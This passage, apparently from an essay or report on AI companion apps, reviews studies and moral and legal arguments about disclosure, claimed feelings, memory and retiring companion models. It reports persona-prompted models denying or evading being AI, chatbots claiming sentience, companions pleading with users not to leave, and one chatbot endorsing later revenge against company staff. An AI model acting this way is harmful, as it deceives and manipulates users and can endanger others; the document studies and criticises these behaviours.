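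The fog and the pie don't deceive Ruth, because she knows that Brandt is a character and has agreed to the story. Her serious question is outside the story, so she hasn't agreed to the false answer "as human as she is". Nobody can settle whether software feels anything, so Brandt's claim to miss her can't be treated as a simple lie. The promise to stay for the rest of her life is about a product she has paid for, and Brandt can keep it only if the company keeps the product running.

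The same words can be different kinds of statement depending on when the companion says them. "Don't leave me" is part of the fiction if Brandt shouts it from a sinking boat, but it puts pressure on a real decision if he says it when Ruth is trying to go to bed. The farewell audit therefore matters even for users who enjoy dramatic characters.

Auditors have tested these statements on different systems and with different methods, and Liao and colleagues call the evaluation of companions fragmented. So comparing the rates below can't show which kind of false statement is most common.

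### Sincere questions about being human

Models usually disclose that they are AI when they have no character to play. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?", combining each question with 35 system prompts and repeating every combination ten times. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. When the prompt gave them a simple persona, a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the disclosure rate fell below 50% for most of them. The rate fell further with an instruction never to break character, and to under 1.5% with an instruction never to admit to being AI.

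The researchers counted evasions, such as "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything", as failures to disclose. But some models did claim to be human. A company could cause this without meaning to deceive anyone, just by telling a persona to stay in character.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, describes a harsher test. The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions, 20 times each. In one question, the user objected to talking to an AI that was posing as a human. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

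Models can leave out that they are AI when nobody asks directly. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), a model asked about its expertise mentioned being AI more than 99% of the time without a persona, but only 24% of the time when it played a neurosurgeon. This omission is less serious than a false answer, but it could still mislead someone who wants medical advice.

All three studies tested general-purpose models, some since replaced, rather than companion apps with their own filters. They show how easily a persona can suppress disclosure, but they don't measure how often Replika or Nomi would give Ruth a false answer.

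Gausen and colleagues propose that a model should always tell the truth when someone directly asks whether it is human or AI. They treat "Are you my girlfriend?" as a question about a role, which a model can answer with yes. Under this rule, Brandt would tell Ruth that he is an AI and could then return to their scene in the fog. Gausen and colleagues also considered a fixed safe phrase, but rejected it because many users wouldn't know it and anyone who wanted to deceive users could train a model to ignore it.

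Their rule would sometimes spoil a scene, such as when one science fiction character asks another whether he is human. That seems a minor drawback, because the user can resume the story immediately, while someone who believes a false answer may act on it for months. The rule is difficult to put into practice. When the researchers added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to prompts that told the model to hide it, disclosure stayed below 25%. They recommend training the model to disclose, or adding a filter that detects the question and checks the answer.

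### Claims to love, suffer or be conscious

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model flagged 21.2% of the chatbots' messages for presenting the chatbot as sentient, for example by claiming to have emotions or a soul. Such claims were 3.9 times as likely in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. Conversations also tended to continue longer after such a claim, though users who were already absorbed may have prompted more of these claims.

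The 21.2% can't be applied to ordinary users because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed, left out logs without signs of delusion, and drew 81% of the chats from GPT-4o. Still, believing that a companion is conscious can become dangerous when the companion disappears. In these logs, one user thought an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and talked about killing its staff. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

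Companies also build claims about feelings into their apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* recorded 171 humanlike features or statements across five apps, 61 of them about inner states such as emotions and desires. Of the 171, 67 were part of the interface rather than generated by a model, so companies can't attribute them to a model's unpredictability. Replika, for example, has a diary of what the character "did" and "thought" while the user was away.

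The company can check part of Brandt's claim to miss Ruth every hour, even though nobody can check whether he has feelings. If no software ran for him between her visits, he couldn't have missed her during that time. Some companions run in the background. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a companion they built and tested with nine colleagues for about a month. Lita's software generated 57,038 candidate "thoughts" and sent users 441 of them. If Lita had told someone "I was thinking about you", that could have described something the software did, but it wouldn't show that Lita felt anything.

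Researchers disagree about how far to restrict what companions say about themselves. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots should neither misrepresent their sentience nor express romantic or platonic interest in users. Gausen and colleagues would let a model play a girlfriend as long as it admits to being AI when asked. The stricter rule would end many relationships, since many companions run on general-purpose models, and the evidence for it comes from people who were badly harmed. A narrower rule could stop companions from presenting feelings as fact when a user sincerely asks, or from appealing to those feelings to keep someone from leaving. No one can prove that a companion feels nothing either, so it should probably admit the uncertainty when sincerely asked.

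### Reminders that the companion is not human

Some US states now require companions to remind users regularly that they are not human. In a 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders could hurt some of the people they are supposed to protect. They say users already know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder might encourage them to confide more and become more attached. Someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them may feel even more alone when it says it isn't a person.

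The fictophilic paradox supports the first part of this argument, but the rest is less certain. People may confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human, but it doesn't follow that reminding them makes them confide more. The two researchers also warn that a reminder could lead someone to consider suicide as a way of joining the chatbot in its own world. Their evidence includes the final message of one young person who died, which shows that such a wish can exist but not that a reminder would cause it.

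They don't reject all reminders. They think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they want research on when to send or pause them. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want studies of the best wording and of how reminders affect emotional dependence.

The case for reminders is strongest for young children. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 Common Sense Media assessment of AI toys, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". For adults, *Playing Games with My Heart* argues that a one-off warning is probably not enough for apps that invite frequent and intimate use, and the British trial's findings on belief in AI consciousness support this view. But a notice that only says "this is an AI" wouldn't correct a belief that the AI is conscious.

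*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that a notice works better when it tells people something new. In an experiment on political persuasion, 98% of participants who saw no label still knew that they had talked to a chatbot, so few would have learned anything from an AI label. But telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence. The experiment didn't involve people in love with the chatbot, so it can't show whether a reminder would distress Ruth. It suggests that a companion company should first find out what its users don't know.

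### What users can get wrong about memory, updates and lifespan

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) notes that people may know a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. A companion's memory is even harder to judge, because users notice when it remembers something but can't see what it has discarded.

Lita had three long-term memory stores, for facts about each user, patterns in the user's behaviour and Lita's own development. Only the store of facts worked as planned. The other two were supposed to merge similar entries and give repeated ones more weight, but the software compared entries by counting shared words, and it separated words at spaces. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the software never found a match. As a result, it discarded 74% of its observations about users' behaviour. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to Lita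 most and 10 of 15 about the one who talked least.

The nine users rated Lita's recall of past conversations at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%. The recall rating was partly deserved, since Lita did keep facts. Only one user agreed that Lita felt itself changing through its conversations, so users didn't believe everything it said about itself. But they had no way to detect the fault, because the list they could request of what Lita remembered about them wouldn't show what was missing. Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault only about four months after the trial. One small trial can't show how common such faults are, but it does show that a company can make a false claim about memory in good faith, and that it needs to check the logs to be honest about memory.

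*Playing Games with My Heart* found misleading commercial claims about what characters can do on Linky, Nomi and Replika, including claims of "infinite" memory. A user who believed this might not save anything before a shutdown.

A companion is also a poor source of information about its own updates. If the company gives Brandt a new model and puts his old conversations in its prompt, he may seem to be the same captain and tell Ruth with apparent sincerity that nothing has changed. The model has no information about the change unless the software supplies it. One user in Moore and colleagues' study asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite new safeguards, then pasted the message into several conversations. The chatbot claimed that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Pasting in a description can restore some of a persona's manner, but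 the chatbot described this as if it kept a mind alive.

Users have the least information about how long a companion will last. According to *Beyond humanism*, Nomi's website has offered "authentic, enduring relationships of any kind". Yet *Playing Games with My Heart* found that the terms of four apps, including Nomi, let the company change them immediately and without notice. "Enduring" may be too vague to count as a promise, and none of these audits measured how often companions themselves promise to last. But a user who takes such a claim seriously can't test it by talking to the companion, because how long the companion lasts depends on the company's money and plans.

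A company could put the facts it does know into the companion's prompt, such as the date of the last model change, what the memory keeps and how much notice users will get before a closure. Brandt could tell Ruth, in his own gruff way, that he can't promise to be there for the rest of her life but that the company has promised her sixty days' notice before a closure.

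## Moral arguments about what developers owe

Captain Brandt can tell Ruth about sixty days' notice only if the company has promised it, and philosophers disagree about whether a company has to make such a promise. It might owe its users only an honest bargain. It might owe them care, because it invited them to rely on a companion, or respect, because they are adults who chose the relationship. Or it might have been wrong to encourage the attachment at all.

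### A product and a fair bargain

On the least demanding view, a companion is a product. The company must describe it truthfully, charge the agreed price and keep to the contract, and it owes a customer who loves the companion no more than one who finds it dull. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* describes the kind of relationship this view assumes, using the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thin" and "thick" relations. Thin relations, such as market exchanges, have a limited purpose and duration, and a contract sets most of what each side owes. Friends and family have thick relations, which carry unwritten duties of loyalty. Danaher doesn't think all relationships with companion robots are thin, but a company that reserves the right to change its terms without notice treats its users as if these relationships were.

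The contractual view assumes that only an agreement between company and customer can create special duties between them, and that adults can judge for themselves what they are agreeing to. Its main advantage is that everyone can know the rules in advance. A court can check whether a company kept its word without having to decide whether a user's love is deep enough to create a duty.

Fair dealing can also require a lot of developers. According to Times Higher Education's *The New Breed*, a review of Kate Darling's book on robots, Darling worries less about a sex robot replacing someone's partner than about whether its maker "can exploit you". Literary Hub's *On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future* compares companion robots with pets. Americans spent nearly $37 billion on pet food and treats in 2019, and some pay $6,500 for a pet's kidney transplant. Vets can charge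 a lot because owners love their animals, but they don't cause the illness, whereas a companion company can withdraw a companion's affection and then charge to restore it. *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends* (Munn and Weijers, 2022) reports that in late 2020 many Replika users found their companion would no longer hug them after the company moved some features behind a paywall. The company said the loss of hugs was an unintended side effect.

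Relying on a contract is a problem because the customer agrees to it before she is attached. Ruth can refuse the terms on the first day and lose nothing, but refusing new terms two years later means losing Brandt. Without breaking any promise, the company has gained far more power over her than it had when she signed up.

### Inviting someone to rely on a companion

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, imagines a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust. The client talks about her fears and her family and comes to depend on the adviser's support. The adviser can't then escape her obligations by saying that she never formally promised anything and that the client chose to trust her. If the adviser was following her firm's script throughout, the firm has obligations too, because it designed the method, knew what it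 would produce and profited from it.

A companion company, Lange argues, is in the same position as the firm. It builds in memory, warmth and gradual intimacy because these make people rely on the product. Its terms of service don't cancel the resulting obligations, just as a clause denying any fiduciary relationship wouldn't free the adviser. (A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, who must put another person's interests first.)

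Lange draws on two principles that apply to different companies. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that someone who intentionally leads another person to form expectations, knowing that person will rely on them, takes on obligations concerning those expectations. This fits an app that advertises a companion "who cares". Robert Goodin argued in 1985 that people who benefit from another's vulnerability have special obligations regarding it. His principle could also cover a company that earns subscriptions from people who treat its general-purpose assistant as a husband, even if the company neither encouraged nor wanted this. Lange similarly argues that a company that foresees and allows such use must either design the assistant to discourage it or accept some responsibility.

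Lange thinks duties of loyalty and care apply with more force to companion companies than to doctors and lawyers, because a companion company helps to create its users' vulnerability. Doctors and lawyers usually meet clients who are already vulnerable, through illness or a lawsuit. Under these duties, a companion shouldn't say "I'll always be here for you" unless the company will honour what that conveys. Lange also proposes independent review of updates that affect established relationships, limits on making money from intimate disclosures, advance notice of personality changes with time to opt out, exportable histories and help moving elsewhere. None of this obliges a company to run a companion for ever.

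Users know they are talking to software that a company controls, but Lange argues that the design produces the expectations anyway and is meant to stop this knowledge from governing how people engage. This is only partly convincing, because someone can love a companion while fully expecting the company to close it, as people who moved to Soulmate after Replika's changes may well have done. Such a user has formed no false expectation for Scanlon's principle to protect, but she can still get hurt, so Goodin's principle protects her better.

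But Goodin's principle needs a limit. Otherwise, a novelist who profits from readers' love of a character would need their permission to kill off that character. Lange points out that fiction doesn't usually build the expectations of a personal relationship through sustained two-way contact. A sensible limit would therefore tie the strength of the duty to how much the company did to produce the attachment and how much it earns from it.

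Lange also argues that it is wrong in itself for a company to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping the power to rewrite the companion's temperament, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Parents can ask a nanny to be gentler at mealtimes, but if they want someone with a different temperament, they have to hire a different nanny. A companion company can change the temperament overnight while the relationship apparently continues, and a user who complains to the companion is addressing something that didn't make the change. Notice and export would reduce the wrong but not remove it. By this reasoning, even a scrupulous company that never releases a harmful update does some wrong by hosting a companion designed this way. Someone can accept the argument about the adviser without accepting this stronger claim.

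### Respect for a relationship that adults choose

Akihiko Kondo's public complaints are mostly about other people, not the company that ended his conversations with Miku. He told Ryall that strangers had sent him death threats and that a senior colleague had told him to stop talking to the press. The first wedding venue he chose asked him not to share pictures in case other couples cancelled. His association for fictosexual people had only four members in September 2023. He wants persecution to end and every wedding venue to accept couples like him and Miku.

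The sociologist Yuu Matsuura has developed a theory of this kind of prejudice. In *Mock Meat, That Imitates Meat but Is Not Meat* (2024), Matsuura uses "human-oriented sexualism" for the social norm that only attraction to flesh-and-blood people is normal. People who accept the norm see love for a drawn character as a substitute for love of a human. Matsuura compares this view to a scene in the animated series *Ghost in the Shell*, in which a character says that Taiwanese monks make imitation meat because they can't forget the taste of the real thing. The Taiwanese activist SH Liao objects that this explanation ignores people who simply like mock meat. In the same way, a drawn character may have started as a picture of a human, but some people want the character and have no interest in the human.

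People were attracted to fictional characters long before companion AI. The *Fictosexual Manifesto* (Liao and Matsuura, 2024) quotes a reader who told the Japanese magazine *Manga Burikko* in 1983 that its nude photographs did nothing for him and that it should print only comics. Other readers also disliked the photographs, and the editor dropped them. Liao founded a reading group in Taiwan in 2019 that gradually became an activist organisation, the first of its kind in the world as far as Matsuura knows.

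Liao also draws on fieldwork to explain differently the distress that Karhulahti and Välisalo called the fictophilic paradox and treated as separate from stigma. Liao argues that people wish a character were human because they have absorbed the idea that only humans are proper objects of love. This may be true of some people, but Kondo wanted Miku to answer him, and someone can want an answer without being ashamed of whom they love.

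The activists are asking society for recognition. Matsuura deliberately sets AI aside for most of the essay, because fictional characters don't need AI. But applied to developers, the activists' argument implies that a company shouldn't treat love for a companion as a symptom, and should give adults as much control as it can over the persona, the memory and the choice of model. That would meet the demand of the #keep4o protesters who wanted to choose whom they talked to.

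A right to choose a partner doesn't oblige anyone to supply one. Kondo can reasonably ask a wedding venue to treat him like its other customers, but it doesn't follow that Gatebox had to keep Miku running for him. Respect for choice alone doesn't establish a duty to keep a companion running, so anyone defending that duty also has to draw on the argument about reliance.

Respecting users' choices requires honesty. People who love mock meat know what they are eating. A companion that presents itself as conscious when a user sincerely asks is more like mock meat sold as beef. A companion that tries to manipulate users into staying when they say goodbye interferes with a choice they have already made.

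### The case against encouraging attachment

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argues that companies shouldn't encourage people to become attached to robot pets. He was responding to proposals to give them to lonely old people. Sony had sold about 90,000 AIBO robot dogs by then, and its marketing described AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts" and "a friend for life". Sparrow thought it perverse to answer loneliness with a robot when society could give old people more chances to meet others.

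He also thought that a pet's inconveniences are part of its value. Owners arrange their days around a dog's needs, and they can be kind to it only because it has needs. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) makes a similar complaint about newer robot dogs, which need no walks, leave no fur on the sofa and never die.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats a companion's lack of a natural ending as a harmful trait, and cites Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting a companion or leaving it idle. It suggests that short design cycles give developers little chance to see what happens late in a relationship. If that is right, developers who promise endless continuity could make it harder for some people to leave.

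The British steering trial is the best empirical evidence for this view. People who used the less friendly versions became less attached, and over the month the researchers detected no loss of lasting benefit.

A month-long average is weak evidence about someone like Andrea, who called her Replika her first real friendship in decades. Sparrow is right that society should offer lonely people more human company, but someone who is lonely now may not have that option. Poonsiriwong and colleagues take a milder position. They don't consider these bonds inherently harmful, and they want AI companions to help people build stronger relationships with other humans.

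### Does loving a machine depend on a false belief?

Sparrow's main argument is about deception. He says that robots feel nothing, while most of what makes a pet worth having depends on its ability to feel. An owner who gets the same rewards from a robot must therefore believe, at some level, that it feels something. Sparrow holds that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that they breach it by giving time and energy to a worthless relationship. The manufacturer does something worse if it intends this delusion, and perhaps even if it only foresees it.

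Sparrow supports the argument by imagining a machine that convinces bedridden grandparents that they are going to dances and going skiing. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents learned the truth and wanted to stay connected. He does not object to robots as entertainment, and his argument would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality.

Danaher replies that critics have treated different kinds of deception as one. A robot can mislead someone about the outside world, for example by giving a false medical diagnosis. It can signal a feeling or ability it lacks, which Danaher calls superficial state deception. Or it can hide an ability it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

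Danaher doesn't think a robot usually deceives people when it signals a feeling. His partner can't look inside his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to judge by how he behaves. He argues that people should judge robots by the same evidence, a position he calls ethical behaviourism. The behaviour has to be complete and consistent, so painted eyes wouldn't show that a robot can see. But if a robot consistently behaves like a friend, he thinks its user is justified in treating the friendship as genuine.

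Inferring feelings from behaviour works less well for companion AI. Kirk and colleagues could make one model more or less inclined to claim feelings by changing a single number. A model trained on human writing can also say "I miss you" whether or not it misses anyone. Danaher argues that the absence of a brain shouldn't outweigh consistent behaviour, but a company's ability to adjust that behaviour gives users a separate good reason to doubt what the behaviour shows.

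In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) focus on the person deceived. They argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, and that the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. This makes wrongful deception easier to study, because researchers can ask users what they believe and measure their well-being. It also means a company can't excuse a harmful false belief by saying it was unintended.

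Danaher is much stricter about hidden abilities and motives. He argues that a company that sells a robot as a friend has entered the world of thick relations, so using the robot against its owner's interests is a betrayal. He recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano supplies the words Christian uses to court Roxane. By this test, a companion's begging a user to stay because longer sessions benefit the company is a betrayal, even if the companion's sadness counts as genuine.

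Lange uses the same play to show a limit of disclosure. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she couldn't hold Christian to promises that Cyrano had written. Likewise, a user who knows which company runs her companion can't make that company answer for a broken promise by talking to the companion.

Sparrow's argument about false belief mostly fails for people who know that their partner is fictional. He claims that someone who loves a robot while admitting it is a machine must subconsciously hold a false belief. But the forum writer who begged for a miracle to make a character real plainly didn't think the character was real already. Sparrow could reply that the false belief lay deeper, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against his claim.

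Other writers explain such feelings without assuming that the person is mistaken. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, compares affection for robot pets with feelings for fictional characters, and denies that sentimentality is involved. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, treats technological illusions as stage magic and performance. Matsuura points out that a lie fails if the listener recognises it, whereas fiction depends on the audience knowing it is fiction.

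Sparrow also argues, without relying on false belief, that love is valuable only when it has a suitable object, and that a machine is no more suitable than a wristwatch. Matsuura would presumably call this the same prejudice that fictosexual people face. Surveys can't settle this disagreement, but a developer doesn't have to settle it. Even if a user's love is worth having, she may believe false things about what the companion feels, remembers or can promise, and the company can avoid creating those beliefs.

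### What has to stay the same

A duty to keep a companion going requires some idea of what has to continue. When Kozaki moved his LovePlus girlfriend to a new version of the game, her script carried over, so he didn't have to choose between her memory and her personality. Users of companion AI may face that choice, because one can be preserved without the other.

Users care about several things at once. In interviews quoted in *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026), 17 participants mentioned the agent's memory of earlier conversations, 14 its stable personality and tone, and 10 the continuing story of its daily life. One participant was pleased that the agent remembered several days later that they liked mangoes.

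Memory alone is a weak basis for identity, because a company could copy Ruth's entire history into a brisk financial assistant. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) adds that a companion that retrieves stored memories can seem to remember events without having grown through them. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that "a persona can persist because infrastructure remembers it."

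The model alone doesn't determine whether a companion remains the same, either. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), one model can support many personas, and an agent can keep its history when the model changes, though the new model may use that history differently. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, however, defend a view on which changing the model ends what they call a virtual instance, even if the user's conversation continues. If the virtual instance were what mattered to Ruth, a platform that sent her most emotional messages to another model could replace Brandt several times in one evening.

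Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, suggests that users may care most about character. A listener can recognise David Gilmour's style in a guitar solo she has never heard, because the style is more than a set of familiar phrases. Perhaps a companion's way of noticing, teasing and disagreeing is also recognisable when the subject is new. Loi distinguishes the continuity of this character from that of its "bearer", meaning the model, process or conversation that produces it. The same character can appear in different bearers and can disappear from a bearer that continues.

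Loi hypothesises that a user can suffer a real loss when an update changes the companion's character, even if no conscious being has ceased to exist, and that she may lose little when the company replaces the model but preserves the character. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments fit this hypothesis fairly well, since people expected to mourn far more when a companion turned cold than when its language improved. Testing the underlying idea of character would require checking whether judges can recognise a companion's character in unfamiliar replies with the name and catchphrases removed.

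Shared history differs because no update can undo it. Ruth and Brandt talked through her driving test, and that remains true even if the company deletes the record. A second captain with the same jokes and files would still not be the one she talked to that night. Lange thinks replacing the model creates much the same situation, in which the record continues but with a new participant.

Users disagree about which of these matters most. The protester who wrote that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o wanted the model, while the user whose companion moved from GPT to Kindroid evidently thought the companion had survived the change. No company can honour a general promise to keep every companion "the same", but it can make narrower promises. Keeping a user's records and the persona she wrote costs little, while keeping an old model costs more and may be unsafe. A company can try to preserve a character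 on a new model and test the result with users, but it can't guarantee success.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) proposes that companies should either enforce continuity in a way others can check or not promise it. Its conditions include a consistent voice, prioritised memory and corrections that carry forward. Few current systems could meet them all, so the honest course for most companies would be to promise to keep the records and say plainly that the companion's manner may change.

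Developers might also owe something to the companion itself, but it is unclear what and on what grounds. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* argues that if a companion were sentient, the law would have to consider its possible interests in continuing to exist, avoiding suffering and not being altered by force. Munn and Weijers put off the question of advanced chatbots' rights until companies have met their duties to users. Weijers (2025), in *Captive friends*, notes that most companions can't leave their users, and asks whether that is bad and for whom. Anyone who follows Danaher in accepting a companion's affection as genuine because of its behaviour should also take seriously its pleas not to be deleted. But a company can design a companion to make such pleas, so they are poor evidence that it has an interest in surviving. It would also be hard to say whether the duty was owed to the model,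 the persona or the single conversation. As a cheap precaution, a company could store retired models without running them, as Anthropic has committed to do, and still withdraw an unsafe one from users.

### Retiring an unsafe model

Suppose a firm has 100 million users and finds that its model too readily agrees with people who talk about suicide. Its engineers can't fix this without changing how the model talks, so the firm must retire the model. About 0.1% of its users, or 100,000 people, are attached to companions that run on it. The numbers resemble those for GPT-4o, but in this hypothetical case nobody doubts the danger.

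All four views imply that the firm should not keep offering the model to everyone, but they differ on what it should do for the 100,000.

| View | More time with the old model | The replacement | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair dealing | None, unless the contract promised it | Whatever the firm wants to sell | Refunds for what customers paid for and won't receive |
| Care for those who relied on it | A short period, if the firm can make it safe enough | As close to the old character as safety allows | Records, help with moving, and grief support |
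| Respect for choice | Longer, for adults who understand the risk | The user's decision, from several options | Control over the persona and memory |
| No encouragement of attachment | Only enough for a safe ending | Useful and friendly, but not a new partner | Help with finding human company |

The hardest disagreement is over whether to give users extra time with a harmful model before withdrawing it. If the model caused one additional death a year for every 100,000 users, and the firm left it running for thirty days after notifying all 100 million users, the firm should expect about 82 deaths in that time. If it moved everyone else at once and gave only attached users the thirty days, the expected number would fall to about 0.08. But attached users may confide in the model and trust it more. If they were ten times as likely to come to harm, the firm would be accepting about 0.8 expected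 deaths to give them a month to say goodbye.

Comparing users to climbers, who may risk their own lives, is a weak defense of user choice here, because the danger falls on people in a suicidal crisis, who may be least able to weigh it when it matters. The firm also can't easily tell who those people will be. If it asks users to apply for extra time, some of those most at risk will apply, and if it searches private chats for signs of love or despair, it intrudes on the people it is trying to respect.

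A supervised farewell might satisfy most of the people who want extra time. The firm could stop open-ended use at once, then offer each attached user a few limited conversations with the old model, with a separate safety check on every reply and a trained person available. The check might spoil the goodbye by altering replies, and the firm would have to drop the idea if it couldn't make the check reliable. Offering a farewell would be generous but optional on the fair dealing view, whereas on the reliance view a firm that had sold the model as a companion would need a good reason to refuse.

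When a firm replaces a companion, Lange's argument supports preserving as much of the old character as the firm can, since users came to rely on it at the firm's invitation. Sparrow would see a convincing copy as a second attempt to attach people to something that can't return their love. A firm could reasonably compromise by letting users carry over their own personas and memories, without telling them that the old companion has come back.

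The views hardly differ on several points. The firm should give the true reason for the retirement, and it shouldn't sell extra weeks with a model it considers dangerous or have companions plead with users to keep their subscriptions. It should let users save their conversations, though those who worry most about attachment might want to warn users that rereading could make it harder to move on. If the firm then advertised the new model as a friend for life, Lange would say it had taken on the same obligations again, while Sparrow would say it had repeated the original wrong.

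## What laws and company policies already require

Ruth has no clear legal right to sixty days' notice before Captain Brandt disappears. China makes companies warn users before a companion service ends, but doesn't set a minimum notice period. European consumer law lets users cancel when a company makes a digital service noticeably worse. California and New York regulate what companions disclose and how they respond to talk of suicide, but their companion laws don't cover closures or updates.

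Laws and company policies are better evidence of what is practical than of what is morally required. If one company keeps a retired model running for its customers, another can't easily claim that this is impossible. But a law can't prove that a moral duty exists, because lawmakers may be wrong about what companies owe.

| Rule | Applies from | What it covers | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
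| China's Interim Measures on humanlike AI services | 15 July 2026 | Services for the public in China that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan; orders to stop the service |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
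| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York's S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Most chatbots, if the user is under 18 or of unchecked age | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
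| Article 19 of EU Directive 2019/770 | Contracts made since 1 January 2022 | Digital services that consumers pay for with money or, in most cases, personal data | The right to cancel |

### Notice, copies and transfers when a service ends

Five Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026. Article 20, in the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires a provider to tell users before it stops a service, or to publish a notice promptly if it can't. The article sets no minimum notice period, so Doubao's twelve days' notice and Qwen's six would both seem to comply.

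Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat records. It doesn't mention bulk export, so Doubao may have complied by letting people select messages one at a time.

European law deals with closure mainly through the contract. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms lists clauses that a court may refuse to enforce against a consumer, including those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice or serious grounds. Replika's terms have included a clause that exempts the company from liability to users for changing, suspending or discontinuing its services. A European user could challenge such a clause, but probably only after her companion had gone, and a court would be more likely to award her money than to bring the companion back.

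Character.AI wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would "intend to notify subscribers in advance" of changes affecting paid features. This is only a stated intention, and it doesn't cover people who use the app for free.

The sale of Character.AI also shows that a promise may be worth little once a company is insolvent. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked the court to let it sell its assets free of all claims, as far as the law allows. If the old company had promised a user a lasting companion, that user would therefore probably have to claim against its remaining money rather than against the new owner.

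The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions to protect users' data in the sale of Character.ai. None of the nine appeared in the company's 48-page standard sale contract (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The agreement that the eventual buyer signed on 16 November allows users' chats to be transferred without their further consent, and the seller's privacy promises end when the sale closes (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The attorneys general say that 2.1 million of the company's American accounts belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

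### Keeping old models and machines running

Some companies have done more than the law requires. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, makes it possible to run a retired model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed about future models. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

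Users can't talk to a model that is only stored, but Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users of its app after retiring it in January 2026. This shows that a large company can keep an old model running after retirement, at least for a limited group. Some companies may not be able to afford to do this for every model, and Anthropic hasn't promised to do so itself.

Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie that cost $799, announced at the end of 2024 that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. The robot depended on the company's servers, so parents faced explaining to a child why a friend had stopped talking. Although it had almost no money left, Embodied then released an update that let the robot connect to a home computer running free software called OpenMoxie.

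The rescue worked only for owners who installed the update while the company's servers were still running, set up the software themselves and paid an outside provider for the language model. Parents who weren't good with computers might therefore have been unable to keep the robot talking, however attached their child was. The robot's manner could also change depending on which language model it used. Still, a failing company made its robot work without its own servers within weeks, and a healthy one could prepare such software years before it was needed.

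After Ubisoft shut down the racing game *The Crew* in 2024, video game players backed a European citizens' initiative called Stop Destroying Videogames, which proposed requiring publishers to leave the games they sell playable when they end support. It gathered nearly 1.3 million verified signatures, more than the million it needed. Reaching a million obliges the European Commission to respond publicly but not to propose a law, so the initiative created no new right by itself.

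The proposal would only require publishers to give players a reasonable way to keep playing without the publisher's support, not to run servers forever. Video Games Europe, which represents publishers, objects that players' private servers would lack the company's protections against illegal content and that the requirement would make online games far more expensive to develop.

The first objection is stronger for companion AI. Unlike a game's old server code, an unsafe model could persuade someone to hurt themselves, and a company that published its weights could never withdraw them. Large models also need computers that few people own. For most companions, a duty like the one players want would therefore have to cover the persona, the memory and the software that connects them to a model, while users would have to find another model themselves.

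### Changes to a companion under European law

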